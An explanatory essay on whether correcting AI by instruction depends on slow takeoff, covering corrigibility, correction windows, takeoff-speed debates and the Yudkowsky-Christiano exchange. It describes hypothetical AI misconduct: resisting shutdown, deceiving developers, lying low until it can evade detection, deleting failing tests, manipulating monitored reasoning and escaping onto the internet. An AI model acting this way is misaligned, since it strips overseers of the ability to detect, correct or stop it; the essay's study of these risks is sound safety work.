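# Does correcting an AI by instruction depend on slow progress and time to act?

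## Correcting an AI by instruction, and the time it takes

An instruction-following AI has the main goal of doing what certain people tell it to do, as they mean it. A value-aligned AI acts on human values that its makers have built into it, without needing instructions. A principal is a person or group whose instructions an AI should follow. One system can have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, its operator and the end user, and notes that their interests may conflict.

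Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, compares the first kind to a good employee. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can think and learn about any subject, roughly as people can.) The employee checks what the boss meant before doing anything large, and avoids plans that would shut out later instructions, such as spending the whole budget or switching off the phone. The AI's goal has to cover what its principals will say as well as what they have said, because an AI devoted only to its latest order would have reason to treat the next one as an interruption.

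Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to clear old entries out of a shared calendar, and the assistant starts deleting a weekly meeting that people still attend. The manager tells it to stop, put the meeting back and remove only entries from before January. An instruction-following assistant does so. A value-aligned assistant may well do the same, but only if its own values favour it, and if flawed values caused the mistake, they may also lead it to respond badly to the complaint. Instructions therefore look attractive as a safeguard, because the makers need not get everything right before release. They can later tell the system to stop, behave differently or accept retraining, which is further training that alters the model itself. This assumes that the original training instilled the goal of following instructions.

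Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues introduced it as a formal problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. A change of goal is therefore a loss by the agent's current standards. Programmers could stop and rewrite the software of 2015 as they pleased, but Soares and colleagues warned that a system at or above human intelligence might be able to interfere.

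Later work uses the term both more narrowly and more broadly. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals. This matters during training, when an AI has only partly learned the intended goal and may already have reason to protect the partly learned version. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word much more broadly in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, for an AI that helps people find and correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones.

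Instruction-following and corrigibility overlap, since "stop" is an instruction, but they can also diverge. Herd concedes that an AI whose goal is to carry out future commands has some reason to stay switched on to receive them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates one of the original conditions for corrigibility as a requirement that the AI preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves. A system that accepts correction today may not meet that condition after a year of upgrades.

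### The correction loop and the correction window

The correction loop has four steps: detecting a failure, finding its cause, making a fix and deploying it. For example, a coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software with little supervision) might learn to delete any test that its code fails.

First, a person or a monitoring program has to notice the problem. Checks before release may have missed it because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and tested and those in which people use it. Engineers then have to find the cause. The instructions may have been ambiguous, training may have rewarded the agent only for finishing with no failed tests, or the deletions may be one symptom of a wider tendency to cheat. Each cause calls for a different fix. A new standing instruction takes minutes to write. Retraining takes longer, and the engineers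 must then check that the new model has not become worse at something else or merely better at hiding what it does. Finally, the fix has to reach the systems in use. A developer can replace the model on its own servers, but copies that other people have downloaded stay unchanged.

Stopping an AI is much quicker than completing the whole loop. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose their "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three lags: from the AI's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. In a case that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run about two and a half hours after that. Ending the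 run halted the behaviour but left the model unchanged, so the case gives little indication of how long a repair would take. The lags also grow with the number of flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team able to review 50 records of AI activity a week would need years to clear 5,000 flags, though they acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

Scott Alexander's essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes what he considers the default plan at AI companies: use the model, set traps for it, find the situations in which it behaves badly, and train each failure away. Every step depends on corrigibility, because the plan assumes the AI is not working against it. An AI intent on keeping its goals would try to hide its failures or convince its trainers that they had fixed one when they had not. If it succeeded, the engineers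 would complete all four steps without correcting anything.

The correction window is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point after which an instruction no longer helps. It can close because the failure has done irreversible damage, or because the AI, or a successor with the same fault, has become able to evade the instruction.

*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) describes the same structure in a simpler setting, AI models inside future mobile networks. It defines an intervention window that opens when a fault becomes detectable and closes when corrective action would come too late to prevent or materially reduce the harm. Monitoring, detection, sending the command and carrying it out all use up part of this window. Because the window opens whether or not anybody notices the fault, slow detection reduces the time left to correct an AI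 and does not postpone the deadline.

### How long takeoff lasts, and whether it comes in jumps

The time available to correct an AI by instruction depends in part on how fast AI improves. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The usual explanation for why it might be short is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. A slow takeoff lasts months to years, and a fast one lasts days to weeks.

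Those lengths are one convention among several, so two people can expect the same timeline and still disagree about whether to call it slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares with others, uses "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes, hours or days. He would call Herd's relatively slow takeoff, which takes months or years, moderate. Christiano defines takeoff by economic growth, without direct reference to AI. He calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a classic "fast" view in which vastly superhuman AI arrives within months of AI fully automating AI research.

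The French AI safety centre CeSIA uses jailbreaks to illustrate why the speed of an AI takeoff matters. Users "jailbreak" language models by phrasing requests so that the models ignore their safeguards, and developers patch these holes in the next version. Developers could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might need to close every hole before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a patch was ready.

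A takeoff is continuous if capability rises smoothly and discontinuous if it jumps, whatever its speed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but does not assume this for calendar time. Suppose each unit of research effort adds the same amount of capability, and automated researchers come to do in a week what used to take people a year. Capability still rises smoothly with effort, but a year's progress now takes a week. Writers have often used "slow" to mean "smooth", which *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticises because a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a discontinuous one.

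Continuous AI progress lets developers encounter a failure first in a weaker system, where it does less harm, and extrapolate from it to prepare for the next one. The speed of that progress determines whether they can finish the repair before the stronger system exists. DeepMind relies on continuity to catch and prepare for failures in this way, but warns that a period of accelerating progress could leave very little calendar time to react.

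### How far capability rises during a correction

Nobody knows in advance how long people will have to correct an AI. How long a correction takes and how fast AI is progressing are easier to observe, and together they give a rough measure of how much the situation changes while people make the correction.

The doubling time, D, is the time in which a measure of capability doubles. One widely used measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. If capability starts at C and doubles every D months, it stands at C × 2^(t/D) after t months. So if a correction takes L months from the first sign of failure to a fix in use, capability at the frontier, meaning that of the most advanced systems, grows in the meantime by a factor of

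2^(L/D).

Suppose the doubling time D is 3.6 months, which corresponds to the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of results from the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the correction takes two months. The factor is then 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5. If the best systems could handle ten-hour tasks when the failure first appeared, they can handle tasks of about fifteen hours by the time the fix is in use. The table gives the factor for other values. Seven months was METR's earlier estimate of D, and one month is hypothetical.

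| Length of correction (L) | D = 7 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 4,096 |

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so halving the doubling time has the same effect as making the correction take twice as long. The formula assumes that D is constant. If progress speeds up during the correction, as recursive self-improvement would imply, the true factor is larger.

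The faulty model does not itself become 1.5 times as capable in those two months, because developers freeze a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what looks like memory is a separate store of notes that the model can consult. The growth comes in other ways. Developers train successors, which may carry the same fault. People outside the company may find tools or techniques that make a released model more capable, which DeepMind calls potentially destabilising because users would gain abilities that had never passed a safety test. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies first use their most capable systems internally, where a faulty one could influence the training of the next.

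Deployed models currently have frozen weights, but that could change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* discusses continual learning, in which a model keeps updating while it serves users. Training and deployment would then merge, and the model could have changed substantially by the time a correction was ready.

*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may rank models without showing how many times better one is than another. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours have a natural zero, so a fifteen-hour task is one and a half times as long as a ten-hour task. But that ratio compares task lengths, and general ability, or the specific ability to evade an order, may not have grown in the same proportion.

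Greater capability also does not necessarily mean greater danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between the capability of AI and the capability of the measures that control it. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster, with or without jumps. To show that control has become inadequate, one also has to explain how the added capability would do harm, for example through misuse or a fault in the AI's goals, and why safeguards could not respond in time. An increase in capability by a factor of 1.5 might have no important effect, or it might enable a system to copy itself out of reach.

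Views differ on whether correcting an AI by instruction works only if progress is slow enough for people to find and fix problems while they can still act. Herd thinks a takeoff of months or years would leave people time to question the AI, stop it and rebuild it. An opposing view is that progress could become so fast that the first serious failure would leave no chance to act. Others doubt that more time would be enough, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* that a smart AI would not, by default, let its developers change its goals. Another view is that AI systems can take over much of the detecting and repairing, so that corrections speed up along with capabilities. A final proposal is to control the pace directly by ordering the AI not to improve itself.

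## The view that gradual progress leaves time to correct

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd argues that developers need only an AI that roughly tries to do what they say. He does not expect them to get its goal exactly right at the start, but he thinks they can use the AI's obedience to find out what is wrong with it.

The developers begin by ordering the AI to tell the truth. They investigate what it understands by "the truth" and what it understands about itself, partly with interpretability methods (techniques for reading a model's internal workings). They tell it to check with them before doing anything consequential, and to run several internal reviews of a plan's consequences. They ask how it would interpret commands they have not yet given, and how its alignment could go wrong. Each time the AI becomes more capable, they repeat the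 procedure.

Suppose an AI's developers ask how it would carry out an order to halve a hospital's electricity bill, and it replies that it would shut off the ventilation at night. The developers have found a misunderstanding before it has harmed anyone, and they can correct it with an instruction or by retraining. A later version may think of many ways to cut the bill that the first could not, so they have to ask again.

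Herd's central claim is that people can "leverage partial alignment into full alignment" if they are careful enough and the AI gets smarter slowly enough. An AI that answers honestly most of the time will reveal some of its faults, and once its developers repair those, its next answers should be more reliable. An AI that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might still seize power to carry out any future command, or kill its principal after the first order so that nobody could interrupt it. Herd thinks people can deal with such dangers through good questions and standing instructions if they act before the AI can control or manipulate them.

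In 2024 Herd thought a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, was quite likely, and his scheme relies on having that time for questions and repairs. He concedes that the scheme would be less workable in a fast takeoff, and that the danger of an AI taking its instructions to extremes might then rule it out. He also thought that pausing AI development would probably be wiser than trying the scheme, and he has since become more doubtful about the scheme. He claimed that it is a better bet than building human values into an AI, and that developers will probably try it anyway.

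### What has to go right

For a correction of this kind to succeed, five things have to be true:

1. The AI roughly obeys its principal.
2. Someone notices the error.
3. The corrective instruction arrives while it can still help.
4. The fix still works on the system as it has become by then.
5. The principal chooses to act.

Takeoff speed mainly affects whether the instruction arrives in time. If each correction takes two months, developers can make twelve in a row during a two-year takeoff but cannot finish one during a two-week takeoff.

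Whether an AI roughly obeys people depends much more on its training than on the speed of progress. Herd accepts that his scheme fails if the AI is not even trying to do what people want, or if it is fundamentally deceptive. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to discover the deception, but without honest help from the AI.

Slower progress gives people more chances to see a system fail before a stronger one replaces it, but some errors are hard to see at any speed. A commenter on Herd's essay gave the example of asking an AI whether an alignment method will still work on superintelligent systems. Nobody can easily check the answer, so training may reward the AI for saying what people want to hear even when they have asked for the truth. Herd replied that the people in charge of the most capable AI would be a small group, and probably less foolish than the average user. That makes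 them more likely to listen to an unwelcome answer, but it does not help if training has already taught the AI to give a welcome one.

Developers may also become less able to see errors. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's main method of checking how its models behave in new situations is to monitor the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Both changes come with greater capability, so they would occur in a slow takeoff too, although researchers would then have longer to develop other methods.

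Whether a fix still works depends on how much the system has changed since engineers diagnosed the fault. A fix that might survive a year of small updates could fail immediately after one large redesign.

Slower progress could make the principal more or less willing to act. It gives people time to reconsider and outsiders time to apply pressure, but it also gives people time to get used to a fault or build a business that depends on the system they ought to switch off. A takeoff lasting years would therefore leave time for correction but would not ensure that the principal uses it.

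### Why rough obedience might be enough

Christiano argues that an AI that is only approximately corrigible might become more so, because even an AI with an imperfect idea of its overseer's preferences can know that the overseer would like that idea to improve. The AI may be quite wrong about how the overseer wants a budget spent and still correctly predict that the overseer does not want to be lied to and wants it to stop when someone presses the off button. Christiano thinks such predictions are fairly easy and should become easier as AI gets smarter.

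He contrasts this with an AI that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and cooperates only because cooperation serves those values. A slight error in the copy would make the AI and the overseer adversaries, and the AI would try to pass the error on to any successor it built. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's line that a corrigible AI "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's preferences", even if its own preferences do not yet match the overseer's.

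Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides guide a walker back after a stumble, whereas someone on a balance beam falls at the first slip. AI researchers call the ravine a basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points that all lead to the same place. The essay that quotes him rejects the image as a misleading description of engineers' work, which is to test a design, work out what is wrong with it and devise a fix.

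Christiano qualifies the claim. Some small changes to an AI could still take it out of the ravine. An AI that learned corrigibility from examples may also fail to show it in situations unlike those examples, so this kind of corrigibility cannot be the only protection against distribution shift.

Herd borrows the idea of a basin but attributes the improvement mainly to collaboration, in which the human notices that the AI is off course and steers it back. In Christiano's version, the AI does much of the correcting itself and can do it as fast as it thinks, so the main danger is a sudden jump. Herd's version depends more on slow progress because people also have to keep up with the AI.

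### A jump between versions

Herd identifies one such jump that can happen however slow the takeoff is. Developers, perhaps with the AI's help, discover a new network architecture or learning rule and want to use it in the next version. In his example, the developers of a system built around GPT-6, a future model when he wrote, replace it with a more capable and efficient model that is not a transformer (the design behind today's language models). They might find it hard to judge whether the new design made deception or hidden reasoning more likely.

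The developers could copy every standing instruction into the new system in an afternoon. But the disposition to follow them came from training the old network, so the developers would have to instil it again in the new one. Their interpretability tools might not work on the new network either. They would have learned a good deal from years of questioning and repairing the old system, but that knowledge might not apply to its replacement.

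They could protect themselves by keeping the old version in service and confining the new one until they had gone through the questions again. A slow takeoff gives them time to do this only if they are willing to wait, and Herd expects competition to tempt them at these moments to sacrifice safety for the new capabilities.

### Why takeoff might be slow

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much as the better version, so the world would have changed radically before AI far beyond human ability arrived. Christiano thinks this pattern fits the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

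Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against gradual progress. Humans are enormously more powerful than chimpanzees despite being close relatives. If AI just short of human level were no more useful than a chimpanzee in a laboratory, it would have little value until a small further improvement made it far more capable. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. He makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, that a weaker AI will be improving itself slowly before any AI can do so quickly. Yudkowsky, who expects a much sharper break, rejects this reasoning.

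Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano thought gradual progress was more likely, but he originally gave a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, and he gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt change.

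His comment includes a simple model of the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. In the model, AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. In the year AI output grows from 1 to 3, total output doubles from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so total output rose from about 1.01 to 2, which is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would complete it. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, and it would count as fast if AI output more than tripled each year. Christiano expected the real takeoff to be slower than the model implies, partly because people and AI produce more together than they would separately, though he also listed complications that could make it faster.

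Even in this borderline slow takeoff, AI would go from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years, and to 300% in the fifth. A developer who needs two months to make a correction could make many in that time, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would get only one attempt. Smooth progress might also be faster. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that in a smooth takeoff, people use AI for AI development early and each improvement speeds up the next, while in a sharp takeoff this happens only near the end.

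### What small steps are worth

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is probably safer on the whole, because gradual progress lets engineers learn from weaker systems first. It also gives several reasons why people might waste this advantage.

Small risks add up even when progress is gradual. If developers go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18%. Going slowly helps only if it lowers the risk of each step enough to offset the number of steps. People have sometimes examined a single dramatic threshold carefully. Before the first nuclear explosion, for example, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The essay suggests that researchers are less likely to do this when capability rises gradually, because no single step seems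 to call for it.

People may also stop checking AI's work. Few people verify a calculator's arithmetic by hand, so few would notice if it were occasionally and subtly wrong. Warnings sound more alarmist with each year that AI becomes more capable without a catastrophe, and a society that has come to depend on AI will be reluctant to scale it back. However, a slow takeoff also makes it more obvious which projects are becoming dangerous and gives outsiders time to impose controls on them. How much this helps depends on how competent the outsiders are.

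### Starting early to keep progress gradual

If gradual progress is safer, it may be possible to choose a course that makes it more likely. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out a policy of releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from each, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further, writing that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines, meaning that AGI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of the plan, reproduces the passage.

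The argument depends on what AI researchers call a compute overhang, which is computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. If developers stopped training larger models for ten years while chips kept improving, they could use far more computing power at once when they started again, and capability might jump. If they instead used the extra power as it became available, capability would rise in smaller steps.

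*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the rest of the case, which its authors do not fully accept. They concede that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even better, but on this argument a slow takeoff is less likely if AGI comes late. By then there would probably be a larger overhang and more companies and countries at the frontier, which would find it harder to agree to slow down.

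In the reconstruction, a month during takeoff is also worth more than a month before it. This is because researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, and can use each generation to help align the next, and because governments tend to regulate in response to events. Pachocki offers some support for the point about research with an example from OpenAI, which could not monitor its models' written reasoning until it had built models that reason in writing.

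One commenter on the reconstruction guessed that a pause would gain about six months now but lose three months later, so avoiding the pause makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another guessed that, for alignment research, time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time beforehand. Together, the two guesses favour not pausing, but neither is backed by measurement. A third commenter objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology.

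A pause might also leave a smaller overhang than proponents of the argument suppose. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that if large training runs stopped, companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Capability would rise quickly when training resumed, but probably not all the way to where it would have been without the pause. Researchers would lose time with powerful models only if developers used up the overhang in months, faster than the slow takeoff that the pause had replaced.

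A commenter on that essay estimated how much overhang a three-year pause might create. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, give a factor of 64. Algorithms might improve by the same factor, and companies might be willing to spend eight times more on a single training run. Together, these would make the first run after the pause about 32,000 times larger. The essay's author replied that this calculation assumes the plans of chipmakers and AI companies don't depend on demand. The estimate is far too high for a pause that halts all AI research, but another commenter thought that a cap on only the largest training runs, which is more realistic, would leave most of the overhang in place. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that an overhang does no harm while the limit is stable and developers cannot evade it, because nobody can use the extra capacity.

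Since 2023 developers have used up most of the spare computing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but finds that demand has outgrown supply, making even four-year-old chips more expensive to rent. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reports that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power. With so little capacity idle, the original reason for hurrying is much weaker.

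The remaining argument is that nobody can suddenly multiply the number of chips, which helps to keep progress gradual. Very large data centres take roughly two to five years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. But sites already under construction would probably keep opening during a pause, and an overhang would build up again.

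A better algorithm could also produce a jump without any pause. In the discussion of Altman's plan, one commenter argued that if AGI depends on a single missing insight, the overhang grows until someone finds it. The thousandfold expansion has made that possibility more serious, because a company that found such an algorithm could switch an enormous number of chips to it. Another commenter asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman was doing. Counting chips can also understate the change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

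Second Thoughts expects the effect of the old overhang to fade over the next few years, and says recursive self-improvement may start driving rapid progress instead. OpenAI had already predicted in 2023 that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. By September 2026, Pachocki strongly expected that the recent pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In 2024, Herd treated a slow takeoff as the likely course of the technology, but Pachocki thinks companies and governments may have to slow it down themselves.

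## The view that rapid progress removes the chance to correct

Herd's procedure is to question an AI, find its faults and repair them, which works only for faults that people survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect the decisive fault to kill everyone. They also expect it to follow a gain in capability so rapid that earlier repairs stop working when people most need them.

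### The first critical try

Yudkowsky sets out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He believes people could align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, because they would work out which ideas succeed, as they have in other sciences. His example is neural networks. For decades, most of them relied on the sigmoid, a fragile function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually got far better results with a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous AI to depend on alignment methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

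The first critical try is the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI has reached that level if, for example, it can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. People can learn from failures before that point, but after it a bad enough failure leaves nobody alive to do so.

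Suppose a company has built nine versions of an AI. Each misbehaved, and engineers found the cause and retrained the model. The tenth version is the first that could win a conflict with the company. The nine repairs are evidence about the tenth version, but none of the earlier versions had a real chance of winning, and the engineers cannot safely give the tenth one as a test. They can stage a fake opportunity for a weaker model and train the model not to take it. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce narrow fixes that would fail in a much smarter system.

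Yudkowsky also argues that people will not encounter all the problems in time. If the problem of an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers appears about midway through the sequence of problems, half of them will appear only after good behaviour has stopped being good evidence. He makes clear that "midway" is a guess. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked outside the laboratory.

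Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks experiments before it can teach people a great deal. How much they can teach depends partly on when AI systems become willing to act against their makers and when they become able to win. If systems start plotting while they are still clumsy, engineers can catch them and test remedies many times. If the ability to win comes long before any wish to use it, people will have very capable assistants to help them prepare. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if willingness and ability arrive close together, or if the early plotters hide well. Rapid progress makes a close arrival more likely, because systems cross the same gap in capability in fewer weeks.

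### Why safeguards might fail together

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gives the best-known reason to expect earlier repairs to fail. He argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, so once an AI becomes good at working far outside its training conditions, its skills will carry over but its obedience and restraint will not.

This is because training corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs, but nothing comparable pushes it towards the right goal. An AI that misjudges how much weight a beam can carry will get wrong answers in every task that involves beams, so many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate belief. But an AI that wants to obey its principal and one that wants to pass its principal's tests behave identically in every test, so training on test results cannot favour the first over the second.

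Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped those ancestors do so. When their descendants became able to reason about almost anything, they kept these desires but did not adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms.

Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. It teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The training that taught it not to dismiss bad news as unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. The shutdown training stops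 working, because an AI that is switched off can achieve very little. The AI now tries to avoid shutdown and will deceive its makers if that helps. Recursive self-improvement could cause such a turn, but Soares does not think it is necessary, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Yudkowsky adds that a fast gain in capability may break many safety properties at about the same time. That would make correction harder because safeguards cover for one another. If an AI starts giving dishonest answers, engineers may notice from its written reasoning. If its reasoning becomes unreadable, they can still test its behaviour, and if the tests miss something, they can still switch it off. When one safeguard fails at a time, the others reveal the failure and give engineers time to repair it. If they all fail in the same week, engineers may never start correcting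 the AI, because they first have to detect that something is wrong.

Even people who expect a sharp break in AI progress accept that an AI may be generally intelligent but still weak for a short time. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that people would probably not use this time well. The essay treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and suggests that this intelligence might at first control very little of what the system does. Engineers experimenting on such a system would mostly learn how to manage its older, specialised parts. By the time general intelligence controlled the system, the AI might already be smarter than the engineers.

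Critics dispute the comparison with evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), one of the replies listed in the review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Quintin Pope argues that human abilities rose sharply because people began to pass on through culture what they had learned, which evolution could not supervise. He argues that AI developers directly train what a model learns, so they have no similar untapped source of sudden gains.

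The review also describes the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. On this view, if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in a wide range of situations, including ones it has never met. Pessimists ask how anyone knows that the AI has learned this motivation rather than something that merely looked like it during training. Both sides could therefore agree that real obedience would last but disagree about whether training produces it. Evolution is a single case, and Soares grants that people who can foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection did. He says that seeing AI pass important capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind.

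### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section in an online chat, and Christiano then joined in. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is the most direct debate between the two views, and much of it is about what people would see before AI became dangerous.

Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, might quickly reach an initial value of less than $10 million a year and then double in value every year. He expected investment in AI to run into trillions of dollars. He also expected AI to double the speed of the whole field's research at some point, with the next doubling taking perhaps six months and the one after that three. Because he expected slightly worse AI to come first, he thought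 that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done so in a month, years earlier.

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He accepted that dangerous AI would have forerunners, but argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology could have less than 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

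Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the population falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the population grows about 22,000-fold. A design change that raises this average by 0.2% can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. He accepted Christiano's point that AI would improve itself slowly before it did so quickly, but thought the interval might be a month, or even an hour.

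An AI's own incentives could also turn a smooth rise in ability into a sudden change in behaviour. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI does nothing suspicious while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, because it would get caught, but it acts once it can hide everything. If a weaker system began to avoid whatever its operators objected to, they would probably be pleased, and might mistake the first sign of trouble for a success. In Astral Codex Ten's numerical version, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. It does best to lie low for a year, which would look like a slowdown to its makers.

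Yudkowsky's last reason for expecting few warning signs was regulation. A company might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology that ends the world, but regulators would need a few more years to approve the car. Economic growth would therefore be a poor measure of how close the danger was.

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that would count against his view if it failed. Yudkowsky replied that his confident claims were about what happens once AI is far above human level, and that the period before would be turbulent. He also doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure the speed of AI progress, which Christiano's whole argument was about. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky should not take credit for surprising events if his view allowed almost anything to happen before AI reached that level. Yudkowsky argued that all the early developments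 Christiano expected could occur and an odd prototype at the edge of the field could still end the world.

Yudkowsky once imagined weak AI doubling the world economy over four years, as Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires, and commented, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." Christiano cares about those four years because people could use them to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky thinks people would still face a critical try at the end, with methods that had never worked on a system of that kind. So part of their dispute is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and knowing the speed of takeoff would not settle it. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen also doubts that more time would be enough.

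The two did find one question on which they could compare forecasts. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the chance each gave to an AI being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky's credit relative to Christiano's would about double. If not, Christiano's credit relative to Yudkowsky's would grow by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

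In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because both men had thought gold unlikely. It was also poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

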